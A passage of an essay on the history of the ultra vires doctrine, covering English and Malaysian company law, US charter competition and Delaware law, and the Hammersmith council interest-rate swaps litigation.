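- **Gifts.** The section covered people "dealing with" the company, which lawyers took to exclude anyone who received a gift from it.
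- **Who decided.** Boards settle broad policy and rarely vote on a van. Courts filled most of this gap by accepting a transaction if they could trace a chain of delegation back to the board.
- **One-way protection.** The section worked only in favour of the outsider, so a company in Bell Houses' position could not use it to collect its fee.

Some of these gaps came from the British wording. Rastogi notes that the directive referred to "acts", which can include gifts, and to the "organs" of a company, which can include a single authorised director. He also thought "good faith" might bring back constructive notice if a court held that an outsider who had the memorandum but did not bother to read it had acted in bad faith. Omar's *Power, purposes and objects* calls the 1972 reforms defective and says that British reforms often raised more questions than they resolved.

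### A guarantee for the wrong purpose

The courts then narrowed the doctrine themselves in *Rolled Steel Products v. British Steel Corporation*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1984 and the official law reports published in 1986. The case concerned a guarantee that a company had the power to give but gave for somebody else's benefit.

*From Ultra Vires to Agency* (*Malaya Law Review*, 1986) describes the arrangement. The Shenkman family controlled two companies, Rolled Steel and SSS. SSS owed about £860,000 to a third company, which British Steel later took over, and Mr Shenkman had personally guaranteed that debt. Rolled Steel owed SSS £400,000. The creditor lent Rolled Steel £401,448. Rolled Steel used the money to repay SSS, which passed it back to the creditor. Rolled Steel then guaranteed the rest of SSS's debt and gave security over its assets.

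The loan did Rolled Steel little harm, since it replaced one debt with another of almost the same size. But the guarantee exposed Rolled Steel to a further liability of about £460,000 for nothing in return, while reducing the risk that Mr Shenkman would have to pay personally. He voted for the scheme without declaring his interest to the board, although the company's articles required him to declare it. British Steel knew that the guarantee served none of Rolled Steel's purposes.

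Rolled Steel's memorandum gave it power to guarantee other people's debts. A guarantee given for a purpose outside the company's objects might still have been ultra vires under the approach in *Re Introductions*, but Lord Justice Slade rejected that approach. He held that capacity depends on the type of act. If guarantees can serve the company's objects, a particular guarantee is within its capacity, regardless of what the directors intended or the lender knew.

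British Steel still lost, because the directors had abused their powers and a lender who knows of such an abuse cannot enforce the resulting contract. Under Slade's reasoning, however, an honest lender with no notice of the improper purpose could have enforced the guarantee, and the shareholders could have ratified it if they all agreed. Neither would have been possible if the guarantee had been beyond the company's capacity.

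*From Ultra Vires to Agency* criticises the decision for bringing the idea of apparent authority into a rule about capacity. In its view, the doctrine existed to control the purposes for which directors used a company's powers. Borrowing money or giving guarantees can serve any business, so if a company's capacity depends only on its powers, it has hardly any limit. The article accepts that the older approach could treat an honest outsider very harshly, but considers this necessary for the doctrine to achieve anything.

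The criticism is right that, after *Rolled Steel*, a company's capacity no longer controlled the purposes for which its directors used its powers. The criticism is weak, though, because purpose is the hardest thing for a lender to check. A lender can read in the memorandum that the company has the power to give guarantees, but can't tell from it why the directors are giving one. Slade LJ left purpose to be judged under the directors' duties, where it affects the directors who chose it and the outsiders who knew about it.

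### The Acts of 1989 and 2006

The government asked Dan Prentice of Oxford University to examine the consequences of abolishing the doctrine. Many of his recommendations went into the Companies Act 1989, whose main provisions on the subject took effect in February 1991. A new section 35 stopped anyone from challenging the validity of a company's act for lack of capacity "by reason of anything in" its memorandum. Estates Gazette found the wording surprising, because the usual problem had been something the memorandum left out.

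The new section protected companies as well as outsiders, so a customer like City Wall could no longer use the objects clause to avoid paying a bill. An outsider's knowledge of the objects also no longer affected the company's capacity, so a dealer who knew that the bakery's objects did not include taxis could now hold the company to the sale.

Section 35A addressed the other half of Jenkins's problem, the directors' authority. A person who dealt with the company in good faith could treat the board's power to bind it as free of any limit in the constitution, including limits set by shareholder resolution or agreement. Knowing that the directors were exceeding their powers did not by itself amount to bad faith. "Dealing" now included receiving a gift. Parliament also passed a general abolition of constructive notice, but no government brought it into force.

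The 1989 Act also made it easier to write a broad objects clause. A company could state that its object was to carry on business as a "general commercial company", which covered any trade or business, so one sentence could replace several pages. Shareholders could also ratify an ultra vires act by special resolution, which Cairns had held in 1875 to be impossible. Relieving the directors of liability for the act required a separate special resolution.

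The Companies Act 2006 reversed the default. Under section 31, a company's objects are unrestricted unless its articles of association (its internal rules) specifically restrict them. The government's standard articles contain no such restriction, so a new company's objects are limited only if someone chooses to add one. For older companies, the Act treats an objects clause in the memorandum as part of the articles, so the clause continues to apply until the shareholders remove it.

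Section 39 repeats the rule that nothing in a company's constitution can invalidate its acts for lack of capacity. Section 40 continues to protect outsiders who deal with the company in good faith. Omar, writing before the Act, expected Britain to join the many countries that had already given companies full capacity.

The protection in section 40 covers the directors' powers, including their power to authorise others, but it does not make every employee an agent of the company. If a junior clerk at the bakery signs a contract for a taxi van, the dealer still has to show that the clerk had actual or apparent authority.

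### The duties that survived

In Britain, a company's contract with an outsider is no longer invalid because it falls outside the company's objects. A restriction on objects can still have serious consequences for the people inside the company.

Section 171 of the 2006 Act requires directors to follow the company's constitution and to use their powers only for the purposes for which they were given. Suppose the bakery's articles confine it to baking and its directors start a taxi service anyway. The van dealer still gets paid, but if the taxis lose £15,000, the company can claim that loss from the directors. If the directors control the company and refuse to sue themselves, a shareholder can ask a court for permission to bring the claim on the company's behalf. The shareholders can also vote to forgive the breach, but the votes of the directors responsible and of people connected with them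 do not count.

Shareholders can try to stop the purchase in advance. This is an exception to the rule in *Foss v. Harbottle* (1843), under which only the company can normally sue over a wrong done to it. Courts have long been reluctant to interfere in company management, and in 1812 Lord Eldon declined to take on "the management of every playhouse and brewhouse in the Kingdom".

Under section 40(4) of the 2006 Act, a shareholder may bring proceedings to restrain an act beyond the directors' powers, but not an act that the company is already legally bound to perform. A shareholder who hears about the taxi plan on Monday can ask for an injunction. If the directors sign on Tuesday before she gets one, she can no longer block the purchase, and only the claim against the directors remains. The right is therefore more useful against a slow, visible change of business, such as building a panel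 factory, than against a single quick deal. The shareholder also needs to find out in time, which is hard if the directors do not announce their plans.

Insiders do not get the protection given to outsiders. If the other party to a transaction is a director of the company or of its holding company, or someone connected with such a director, section 41 lets the company cancel a transaction that exceeded the board's powers under the constitution. Whether or not the company cancels, the director and any fellow director who authorised the transaction must hand over any gain and compensate the company for its loss. The law treats insiders differently because a director can be expected to know the company's constitution, and because a company might need protection from a director who also stands to benefit, as Mr Shenkman's guarantee shows.

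Charitable companies remain closest to the old law. Under section 42, an outsider can rely on the protections only if he did not know that the company was a charity, or if he paid full value and did not know that the act was beyond the constitution or the directors' powers. Someone who knows that he is receiving a gift from a charity cannot rely on them, even if he honestly believes the gift was proper. A donor gives money for a stated purpose and has no shares to sell if the directors abandon it, so the case for protecting the purpose is stronger for charities.

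The modern British rule resembles the arrangement that Blackburn described in 1875. An objects clause limits what directors may do to shareholders who have not agreed, and a majority cannot ignore it simply because it has become inconvenient. The main practical difference is that the limit now applies only if a company chooses to adopt it.

### Did Malaysia revive the doctrine?

Malaysia inherited the English rule and, like many other countries, softened it by statute. Section 20 of its Companies Act 1965 provided that an act was not invalid merely because the company lacked the capacity or power to do it. Lack of capacity still mattered in three types of proceedings: a claim by a shareholder or secured lender to restrain the act, a claim against the company's officers, and a minister's petition to wind up the company.

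The Companies Act 2016 replaced the 1965 Act and omitted its section 20. Two Malaysian lawyers, Chan and Lim, warned in April 2017 that the omission might have revived the doctrine at full strength for some companies. Section 21 of the new Act gives a company full capacity to carry on any business or activity. But under section 35(2), if a company's constitution sets out objects, the company "shall be restricted from" any business or activity outside them.

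Chan and Lim argue that the second provision must qualify the first. Otherwise section 35(2) would have no effect, and courts presume that Parliament intends every provision to have one. A specific rule also normally prevails over a general one. On this reading, a company with stated objects has no capacity beyond them, and without the old section 20, any contract it makes outside them is void. This would affect existing companies as well as new ones that choose to state their objects, because an existing company's memorandum became part of its constitution under the new Act, and older memoranda routinely contained objects clauses.

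The 2016 Act abolished constructive notice, but this helps a supplier only where the dispute is about the directors' authority or their misuse of a power. If the contract is void for lack of capacity, the supplier's ignorance makes no difference, as the veneer supplier in *Beauforte* found.

The omission is hard to explain as a deliberate change of policy. Malaysia's Corporate Law Reform Committee had recommended keeping section 20 for companies with stated objects, and Chan and Lim found no explanation of why the Act departed from its advice. Singapore kept an almost identical section. Australia's statute expressly provides that an act is not invalid merely because it goes beyond the company's objects.

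Their reading is plausible, but a court could reach another result. "Restricted from" might mean only that the company and its directors must not carry on the business, and that the directors bear the consequences if it does. Section 35(2) would not then be redundant, because shareholders could rely on it to restrain the act or to support a claim against the directors. Section 21 would keep the contract valid for the supplier. The difficulty with this view is that other countries thought an express provision was necessary to protect the validity of such acts. Canada's federal company statute also forbids a company to carry on a business that its articles rule out, but a separate provision states that a breach does not by itself make the act invalid.

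Chan and Lim based their warning on the wording of an Act only a few months old, and they cited no decision on how the two sections fit together. They also thought the danger was smaller than it would have been in 1875, because most Malaysian objects clauses are wide and under *Rolled Steel* many misused powers remain within a company's capacity. They advised anyone dealing with a company that has stated objects to read the clause carefully before signing.

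## Corporate purpose in the United States: states competing for company registrations

British companies escaped the ultra vires rule by drafting broader statements of purpose, and later through legislation. American companies could also escape it by choosing where to register, because a company registered in one state could do business in the others. A state that wanted registration fees could therefore attract companies by dropping limits that its neighbours still enforced. This rivalry between states is called *charter competition*, after the charter, the document that creates a company and sets out what it may do.

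### Charters that fixed purpose, size and life

In the early United States, people who wanted to form a corporation had to persuade a state legislature to pass a law creating it. According to Open Casebook's *The Delaware General Corporation Law*, that law set out the corporation's powers and its shareholders' rights. Such a law, called a *special charter*, typically named one undertaking, such as a bridge or a bank, and often limited the corporation's capital and lifespan. Butler (1985) describes the early charter as an exclusive privilege for a few. Delaware kept the system until 1897. Simmons, in a 2020 review for Jotwell, reports that applicants there waited two years on average and that critics feared corporate lobbyists' influence on the legislature.

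Under a general incorporation law, anyone who met standard conditions could form a company by filing papers. *The Political Economy of Corporate Charters* argues that competition between states helped spread these laws, beginning with the states hit hardest by the financial crisis of the late 1830s.

Lamoreaux and Novak note that most early general laws still placed many restrictions on companies, because people worried that the wealthy would use companies for private advantage. Pennsylvania's law covered manufacturers of listed goods such as textiles, iron, paper and salt. It limited each company's life to twenty years and forbade it to buy shares in other companies. New York capped the capital of business companies at $5 million until 1890.

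### A 99-year lease of sleeping cars

The Central Transportation Company registered under Pennsylvania's law in 1862 to carry passengers in railway cars built under certain patents. It had $200,000 in capital and a life of twenty years. In February 1870 the legislature extended its life by 99 years, let it double its capital, and empowered it to lease or transfer its "railway cars and other personal property" to other companies.

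Eight days later, Central Transportation leased practically its whole business to a competitor, Pullman's Palace Car Company. Pullman's received 119 sleeping cars, contracts with 16 railroads, the patents and the cash. It agreed to pay $264,000 a year for 99 years, and Central Transportation promised to stay out of the sleeping-car business during the lease.

Pullman's used the cars until 1886, then offered to return them and declared the lease over. Central Transportation sued for $198,000, the rent for the last three quarters. Pullman's argued that the lease had been ultra vires from the start, and the United States Supreme Court agreed in *Central Transportation Co. v. Pullman's Palace Car Co.* (1891).

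Central Transportation's lawyer, John Johnson, made two good arguments. He said his client was an ordinary manufacturer, which could sell or lease its property as freely as any individual. He also said the legislature had evidently passed the 1870 Act with this lease in mind, since the company signed the lease eight days later.

Justice Gray rejected both. He held that a company chartered to carry passengers owes the public a service in return for its charter, and can't give up that service for 99 years without the legislature's consent. He also read the 1870 Act narrowly, because courts resolve doubts about a state grant against the company that asked for it. On his reading, the Act confirmed that the company could hire out cars in the ordinary course of business, but did not let it lease out the business itself.

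Gray gave three reasons for treating contracts outside a charter as void. Outsiders must take notice of a company's legal limits, shareholders should not bear risks they never accepted, and, "above all", the public has an interest in companies staying within the powers the law gives them. *Ashbury*, which the Supreme Court cited with approval, had produced the same result in Britain.

Pullman's had enjoyed the business for sixteen years, but neither side's performance could make a void contract valid. However, Gray accepted that courts could order a company to return, or pay for, property it had received under such a contract. In a later suit, the Supreme Court ruled in 1898 that Central Transportation could recover the value of the property it had handed over, but not the rent.

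In *Union Pacific Railway Co. v. Chicago &c. Railway Co.* (1896), the Court accepted the same exception as the British courts for acts fairly incidental to a company's business.

### The sugar and oil trusts

Pullman's had used the public interest as an excuse for not paying rent. State attorneys general had a better claim to speak for the public, and they could ask a court to dissolve a company that had abused its charter.

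Their main targets were the trusts. To form a trust, the shareholders of competing companies handed their shares to one board of trustees and received certificates that entitled them to part of the combined profits. The companies still existed as legal entities, but the trustees controlled them all.

The owners of more than a dozen sugar refining companies set up such a trust in 1887. New York's attorney general sued to dissolve one of the companies, North River Sugar Refining. The company replied that it had done nothing, because its shareholders had transferred their own shares. In *People v. North River Sugar Refining Company* (1890), New York's highest court held that when all the shareholders acted together to change control of the company, their act counted as the company's own. The company had surrendered the independence that its charter required, so the court upheld the order dissolving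 it. The court did not need to decide whether the trust was an illegal monopoly.

Ohio brought a similar case against the Standard Oil Company of Ohio, whose shareholders had joined an oil trust in 1882. In *State ex rel. Attorney General v. Standard Oil Company* (1892), the Ohio Supreme Court held that the company was in effect a party to the trust agreement and had no power to be one. The state had missed a five-year deadline for revoking the company's charter, so the court instead ordered the company to stop performing the agreement.

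Both states had used company law to attack a monopoly. But each could do so only against companies it had chartered, and their owners could get a charter elsewhere.

### New Jersey's business

New Jersey had already provided an alternative. *The Historical Race* (Yablon, 2007) describes statutes of 1888 and 1889 that gave the state's companies an express right to buy and hold shares in other companies. One New Jersey company could now own all the refineries, and its directors could run them much as the trustees had. The owners of the sugar trust moved their businesses into a New Jersey company, American Sugar Refining, in 1891. Standard Oil's owners made a New Jersey company the parent of their group in 1899.

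The state revised its entire company law in 1896. During the 1890s it removed limits on how large a company could grow and how long it could last, and gave founders more freedom to define a company's powers. Its disclosure rules were also somewhat weaker than those of many other states. In a 1933 dissent, Justice Louis Brandeis called this competition between states a race "not of diligence but of laxity".

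New Jersey profited from company registrations. By 1896 its governor could describe the state as "practically out of debt", and it had no statewide taxes. By 1905 it had begun to return part of its school tax to local governments. In return, the companies' owners wanted to escape ruinous competition with one another, according to *Taxing Conditions*, a dissertation on the states' financial interest in company law.

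Law professors have usually followed William Cary's 1974 account of what happened next. In 1913 Governor Woodrow Wilson persuaded New Jersey to pass the "seven sisters", laws that restricted trusts and holding companies. Delaware then took the lead in company registrations because it had copied New Jersey's earlier law and kept it.

Yablon calls this history "mostly wrong". In 1881 and 1882 New Jersey was already registering more companies than Pennsylvania, the country's second-largest industrial state. It was also losing ground well before 1913. New York registered more companies than New Jersey in 1901. By 1910 New York's annual total had quadrupled and Delaware's had almost tripled, while New Jersey's had fallen slightly. Sarath Sanga, whose paper Simmons reviewed, dates the start of the decline to shortly after 1903 and attributes it to other states copying New Jersey's law. The seven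 sisters laws didn't start the decline, but they probably made a recovery much harder.

Delaware's 1897 constitution ended special charters for almost all companies. In 1899 the state passed a company law nearly identical to New Jersey's and set a lower franchise tax, the yearly charge a company pays to stay registered. Delaware had many rivals. In 1902 *The American Lawyer* carried advertisements for companies registered in Delaware, Maine and South Dakota, and one of the advertisements announced, "This beats New Jersey."

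South Dakota, West Virginia and the District of Columbia competed for company registrations by offering very low fees and strong protection for company promoters, but all three failed. Their failure is evidence against the view that companies simply choose the weakest rules. *Jurisdictional Competition and Corporate Law* attributes long-term dominance partly to a state's legal infrastructure, which rivals cannot copy as quickly as a statute. Not every state responded to New Jersey by loosening its company law. *Antimonopoly and State Regulation of Corporations* (Lamoreaux, 2023) finds that New Jersey's changes encouraged other states to pass many new corporate tax laws.

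### Delaware's present rules

About half of all listed American companies are registered in Delaware. Section 102(a)(3) of the state's *General Corporation Law* requires a company's certificate of incorporation to state its business or purposes, but the certificate can simply say "any lawful act or activity". This wording includes every lawful activity in the company's purposes, "except for express limitations, if any". A Delaware company therefore has a narrow purpose only if its founders or shareholders choose one, as has also been the case in Britain since 2006.

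Cox and Hazen, in *The Scope of the Authorized Business and Duties to Other Constituencies*, give two reasons why the ultra vires doctrine declined across the United States. People stopped thinking of a company as a concession from the state, and judges and legislators recognised that undoing contracts honest people had relied on was unfair. Some states no longer require companies to state any purpose at all.

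Section 124 of the Delaware Code covers companies that do have a limit and exceed it. Lack of capacity or power does not make a company's act invalid, but someone can still raise it in three kinds of proceeding:

- A shareholder can ask a court to stop the act.
- The company can claim its losses from the directors or officers responsible. A receiver, a trustee, or shareholders suing on the company's behalf can also bring this claim.
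- The state's attorney general can ask a court to dissolve the company or to stop the unauthorised business.

An outsider such as Pullman's cannot use any of these to avoid paying rent. *Ultra Vires Acts*, in the Texas Business Organizations Code, also rules out lack of capacity as a claim or defence.

Unlike a British shareholder, a Delaware shareholder can ask the court to set aside a contract that the company has already signed. The court may do so if all the parties to the contract are before it and the result would be fair. Suppose the bakery is a Delaware company that may only bake, and its directors have ordered a taxi van. The dealer has spent $500 fitting a taxi meter and expects a profit of $3,000. If the court cancels the order, it can award the dealer the $500 but not the $3,000. Outsiders who contract with a limited-purpose Delaware company therefore still bear some risk.

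A shareholder who challenges a transaction under section 124 must seek an injunction. In *Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority v. Volgenau* (2012), a shareholder claimed that a merger had violated the company's charter. The court held that section 124 protected the merger because the shareholder had not sought an injunction. It allowed a separate claim that the directors had breached their duties by approving the merger to continue. A commentator at Widener Law was surprised, because he had understood the section to cover only true ultra vires claims. On the court's wider reading, the section can also protect a transaction that breaks some other term of the charter.

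### Does the competition hurt investors?

Cary, whose 1974 article started the modern argument about states competing for company registrations, called this competition a race for the bottom. *Havens for Corporate Lawbreaking* (2026) summarises his reasoning: states want franchise taxes, and managers have a large say in where a company registers, so states write laws that favour managers over scattered shareholders.

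Ralph Winter replied that Cary had ignored the markets. If a share is worth $100 under strict rules, but lax rules let managers divert $3 of that to themselves, informed buyers will pay only $97 under the lax rules. The company then raises less money when it sells new shares, and its lower share price makes it easier for a rival to take over. Winter therefore expected states to compete by offering laws that make companies more valuable. Roberta Romano argued that Delaware stays ahead because its legislature depends on franchise taxes, and so responds quickly to what companies need, and because its judges have long experience and a large body of past decisions.

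Winter's reply works best for a company that is about to sell shares, because its founders bear the $3 loss themselves. It is weaker for an established company that needs no new money. If that company moves to a laxer state, its existing shareholders bear the loss. They normally have to approve the move, but many own too few shares for it to be worth their time to study the legal consequences.

Researchers have tried to settle the argument by comparing companies' market values. Robert Daines (2001) found that Delaware companies were worth more than similar companies registered elsewhere, and were more likely to receive takeover bids. Guhan Subramanian (2004) found that only smaller Delaware companies had this higher value, and that it disappeared after 1996. Neither study fully separates the effect of Delaware law from the effect of which companies choose to register there.

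The evidence on Nevada, which has used rules that favour managers to attract companies, is also divided. *Havens for Corporate Lawbreaking* cites Michal Barzuza, who argues that these rules make it easier for managers to enrich themselves at shareholders' expense. It contrasts her view with that of Ofer Eldar, who found that the rules increased the value of some companies, particularly small ones with few institutional shareholders. Eldar's finding is plausible, since a small company may save more by avoiding lawsuits than it loses through weaker supervision, but we can't infer much from it about a company the size of Tesla.

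Tesla made the question urgent. In 2024 a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package, reportedly worth around $50 billion. Tesla then asked its shareholders to approve a move to Texas. Its board hired a law professor, Tony Casey, who reported that any extra value from being registered in Delaware was "non-existent or unknowable". This gave the board little financial reason to stay, though it gave no financial reason to leave either. Tripadvisor, The Trade Desk and Neuralink are among the other companies that have left Delaware in recent years. (The Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's package in December 2025.)

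Delaware responded in March 2025 with a law that gave controlling shareholders more protection from lawsuits over their deals with the company and narrowed the range of records that shareholders can inspect. Two months later Texas allowed listed companies to set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3 percent, for shareholders who want to sue on the company's behalf. In a company worth $1 trillion, a 3 percent minimum would be $30 billion in shares.

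Both changes make managers or controlling shareholders harder to sue, which fits Cary's prediction about the direction of the law better than Winter's. They do not prove that investors have lost money, because some shareholder suits cost a company more than they recover. Company values also can't settle the wider question. *Havens for Corporate Lawbreaking* points out that a rule could make a company more valuable by letting it profit from breaking the law. Lucian Bebchuk had earlier warned that competing states have reason to attend to managers and shareholders and ignore everyone else.

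### Are illegal acts ultra vires?

Kent Greenfield, a law professor at Boston College, argued in his 2001 article *Ultra Vires Lives!* that the word "lawful" still limits what companies may do. BC Law Magazine's *Novel Theory Gets Its Day in Court* describes his argument. The state charters companies only for lawful purposes, so a company that breaks the law exceeds its powers, and a shareholder can ask a court to stop it. If the Delaware bakery poured waste oil into a river to save money, one shareholder could seek an injunction under section 124, even if she benefited from the saving. Greenfield also applied the argument to conduct abroad and to breaches of international law.

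A Louisiana public pension fund used the theory against Hershey, the chocolate maker, in 2012. It alleged that Hershey's board had involved the company in forced child labour on cocoa farms in west Africa, and asked to inspect its records. In March 2014 a Delaware judge, Travis Laster, allowed the case to continue because the fund had shown a credible basis for inferring wrongdoing. The ruling did not establish that a breach of international law is ultra vires, because credible basis is a very low standard and the fund was only asking for documents. The magazine nevertheless presented it as a breakthrough for Greenfield.

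One objection is that Delaware already punishes directors who knowingly break the law. Its courts treat this as disloyalty, even if the company profits. In the *Massey Energy* case, which followed a mine explosion that killed 29 people, the judge wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." Directors must also try in good faith to monitor whether the company obeys the law.

Greenfield's theory would still be useful, because an injunction against an unlawful act need not depend on what the directors knew. That could matter most in Nevada. According to *Havens for Corporate Lawbreaking*, Nevada law has no comparable duty to monitor, and a shareholder of a private company generally needs 15 percent of the shares to inspect its records. Listed companies can refuse inspection entirely. But Nevada, like every other state, allows companies to exist only for lawful activities, so the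 theory should in principle apply there too.

The theory may also cover too much. A delivery company whose drivers sometimes park illegally would be acting ultra vires each time, and any shareholder could take it to court. Open Casebook states the rule more cautiously, as one against a "policy" of illegal activity, and a judge can refuse an injunction over a trivial violation. These two limits mostly answer the objection, though courts would have to decide how serious or regular the lawbreaking must be.

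Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel went further, arguing that managers should break rules when it is profitable. On their view, a fine works like a price. This is defensible if the company expects to pay for all the harm it does, but companies often escape detection. If the bakery's oil does $1 million of damage and the bakery has a one-in-five chance of being caught and fined that amount, the expected fine is only $200,000, and the bakery would go on polluting whenever doing so saved it more than that.

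Greenfield's theory has a practical weakness that is harder to answer. It relies on shareholders to bring the case, but they often gain from the lawbreaking. *Havens for Corporate Lawbreaking* instead recommends that public enforcement agencies more closely scrutinize companies registered in places that have weakened directors' duty to obey the law.

### Companies that lenders keep narrow

Some founders still choose a narrow purpose because it makes borrowing cheaper. In a *securitisation*, a bank or other business sells assets that produce income, such as mortgages, to a separate company, which pays for them by selling bonds to investors. Property developers use similar companies to own a single building and borrow against it.

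The lender wants this company to do nothing else. If it also ran a hotel, the hotel's suppliers and injured guests could claim against it, and the lender would have to worry about a business it had never examined. The company's constitution therefore limits it to owning the named assets, and usually forbids it to take on other debts or mix its money with its parent's. The loan agreement repeats these limits, so the lender can treat a breach as a default. The lender is in a stronger position than the creditors in *Beauforte*, who had no such right, because it does not depend on the ultra vires rule.

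Lenders also fear that a parent company in trouble will put the healthy subsidiary into bankruptcy too, which would stop them from seizing the building. American courts generally will not enforce a borrower's promise never to file for bankruptcy. Lenders therefore ask for one or two independent managers from outside the group, who must consent before the subsidiary can file.

General Growth Properties tested this arrangement in April 2009. It owned or managed more than 200 shopping centres, many through separate subsidiaries of this kind. The credit crisis had made it almost impossible to refinance loans as they fell due. The parent filed for bankruptcy along with many subsidiaries, including some that were solvent and up to date with their payments. Shortly before the filing, the group had replaced several of the independent managers, some of whom learned of their dismissal only afterwards.

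Several lenders asked the bankruptcy court in New York to dismiss the subsidiaries' cases as filed in bad faith. Judge Allan Gropper refused in August 2009. The lenders had apparently expected the independent managers to protect them by refusing consent. But the subsidiaries' documents gave those managers the duties of a Delaware company director, and the director of a solvent company owes these to the company and its shareholders. The shareholder here was the parent, so the managers could take the needs of the whole group into account. Gropper also thought a subsidiary did not have to wait until its own loan fell due before seeking bankruptcy protection.

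The lenders still kept the main benefit of a narrow purpose. Gropper stressed that he was not merging the subsidiaries' assets and debts with the parent's, so the group's creditors could not share a mall's value equally with the lender that had financed it. The lenders kept their security, and the eventual settlement gave them full repayment over a longer period, but they lost control over timing. Lawyers for later lenders responded by tightening the clauses on how a parent can replace independent managers and whose interests those managers must consider.

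### Benefit corporations

Founders of a *public benefit corporation* adopt a purpose because they want directors to serve some public good, such as cleaner rivers, without fear that shareholders will sue them for giving up profit. Delaware has offered this form since 2013. The company names at least one public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, and its directors must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of others whom its conduct materially affects.

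This purpose does little to restrict what the company may do. A bakery that commits to hiring former prisoners can still operate taxis if its certificate also allows any lawful activity. The stated benefit affects how the directors weigh their decisions but leaves them wide discretion, because a court will normally accept an informed and disinterested decision that a sensible person could have made.

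Few people can enforce the commitment. The former prisoners can't sue, because directors owe no duty under the statute to the people meant to benefit. Shareholders can, but only if together they own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The company must report to its shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years. A large enough majority of shareholders can vote to remove the public benefit from the certificate.

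## English councils: a strict limit on powers, then a general power

Companies in Britain and most American states can now choose whether to restrict their own purposes, but English councils never had that choice because Parliament set their powers by statute. Until 2012, a council that wanted to do something new had to find an Act that allowed it. In 1991 this rule voided a whole class of contracts between about 130 councils and about 80 banks.

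### Hammersmith's bet on interest rates

In an *interest rate swap*, two parties agree to pay each other interest at different rates on the same notional principal, a sum that neither lends the other. Suppose a bank agrees to pay a council a fixed 10 percent a year on £10 million, and the council agrees to pay the bank the market rate. Whichever owes more pays the difference. If the market rate averages 8 percent, the council receives £200,000 for the year. If it averages 15 percent, the council pays £500,000.

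A borrower can use a swap to reduce risk. A council that owes £10 million at a variable rate could take the other side, paying the fixed 10 percent and receiving the market rate, which it passes on to its lender. Its interest cost then stays at 10 percent even if market rates change. The Bank of England's *Local authority swaps* (1991), written evidence to a parliamentary committee, describes another prudent use. Councils could borrow cheaply at fixed rates from the Public Works Loan Board, a central government lender. For a council that wanted variable-rate debt, borrowing there and swapping was sometimes cheaper than borrowing at a variable rate directly.

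The London borough of Hammersmith and Fulham used swaps mainly to bet on falling interest rates. Its real borrowings were £390 million in March 1989, but it had entered into 592 swaps with a total notional principal of £6,052 million, more than fifteen times as much. Hill (1990), in *Legal Capacities of Statutory Bodies in Relation to Financial Dealings*, reports that the notional principal rose from £135 million to £3,727.5 million between April 1987 and July 1988. Interest rates then rose, and the council stood to lose well over £100 million.

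The officers who made the deals lacked the training and experience for such a market. They had taken no legal advice before they started, and they told councillors too little in their reports. In February 1989 the council stopped paying the banks. Its auditor, Tony Hazell, asked the courts to declare the transactions unlawful.

### Three courts and an insurance policy

In *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham London Borough Council and Others* (1991), the House of Lords started from the rule that a council can do only what Parliament has expressly or impliedly authorised. No statute mentioned council swaps, so the banks had to show that councils had an implied power to enter into them.

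The banks relied on section 111 of the Local Government Act 1972, which lets a council do anything "calculated to facilitate, or … conducive or incidental to" its functions. This resembles the implied power that let a bakery company buy a delivery van. Councils may borrow, borrowers have to manage their interest costs, and a swap can help them do so. The banks conceded that the purely speculative deals of 1987 and 1988 were unlawful, but they hoped the court would uphold later deals that the council had made to reduce its exposure.

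The Divisional Court, which heard the case first, thought this read section 111 too broadly. Paying interest is incidental to borrowing, so a deal that eases the burden of interest is at best "incidental to the incidental". The judges accepted that swaps could be useful to a careful council, but did not think this gave councils the power to enter into them.

The Court of Appeal disagreed, comparing a swap with an insurance policy. Nobody doubts that a council may insure its town hall, even though the policy is a separate contract from the one to buy the building. The court held that a council could likewise enter into a swap to manage the risk on a particular debt, but that a swap made to trade for profit was unlawful. It also allowed deals that a council made in good faith to limit its losses from earlier swaps while it was unsure whether those swaps were lawful.

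In January 1991 the Lords restored the first decision and held that councils had no power to make any swap. Lord Templeman, who gave the main speech, reasoned that a swap left the council's loans unchanged, so even a swap matched to a loan was speculation on interest rates. He also held that "debt management" was not a function in its own right. Schedule 13 to the 1972 Act set out in detail how councils could borrow and account for repayment. The Maitland Chambers case summary, *Hazell v Hammersmith & Fulham LBC (1991)*, explains that this scheme was inconsistent with an implied power to swap. Parliament had expressly given building societies the power to make swaps, which suggested that it would have done the same for councils if it had wanted them to have that power.

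The statutory reasons are stronger than the point about speculation. Templeman himself observed that most users of the swap market want to eliminate uncertainty, and a council that fixes the cost of a variable-rate loan does that. The insurance comparison is hard to rebut on economic grounds, but accepting it would have made the validity of each swap depend on why the council made it, which a bank can't easily check.

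### Returning the money

Many banks had balanced a council swap with an opposite swap with another party, and the second swap was still binding even though the council swap was void. A bank that had expected the council's payments to cover its own payments on the second swap had to buy a replacement at current prices. The banks estimated that replacing their council swaps would cost £500 million to £560 million in total, according to Mr Justice Hirst in the High Court's *Re Interest Rate Swap Litigation* (1991).

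If each side returned all the payments it had received, councils would owe the banks about £125 million net. By October 1991 there were 203 lawsuits in progress, and in ten of them the councils were suing because they had paid more than they had received.

One dispute, between a German bank and the London borough of Islington, reached the House of Lords. In June 1987 the bank paid Islington £2.5 million at the start of a swap, and Islington was to repay the money gradually through its later payments. According to the House of Lords' *Westdeutsche Landesbank Girozentrale v. London Borough of Islington* (1996), the council had paid back £1,354,474 before it stopped. The bank claimed the rest. The Court of Appeal's *Westdeutsche Landesbank Girozentrale v Islington London Borough Council* (1993) records that the trial judge awarded £1,145,525.93, plus £446,368.81 in interest.

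The law of restitution, which makes people return benefits they have no right to keep, entitled the bank to the principal because it had paid for obligations that never legally existed. By the time the case reached the Lords, the dispute was about interest. Evans (1996), in *Westdeutsche decided at last*, reports that the Lords voted three to two to award simple interest from the day the council received the money. The majority refused compound interest because Islington had not known the contract was void when it received the payment, so it owed the bank a debt but did not hold the money as a trustee.

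The bank therefore recovered what it had paid out, but not the profit it had expected from the swap. Many other banks did similarly well, according to Euromoney's *When even judges don’t understand the law*. Banks still wrote off an estimated £600 million in total through failed claims and settlements.

### Whether the banks should have known

The case for the Lords' decision is that local taxpayers had not agreed to the bets and, unlike investors who can sell their shares, would have had to move house to avoid paying for them. The council's own safeguards had also failed, since councillors did not understand what the finance officers were doing. Because the contracts could not bind the council, residents were still protected after every other check had failed.

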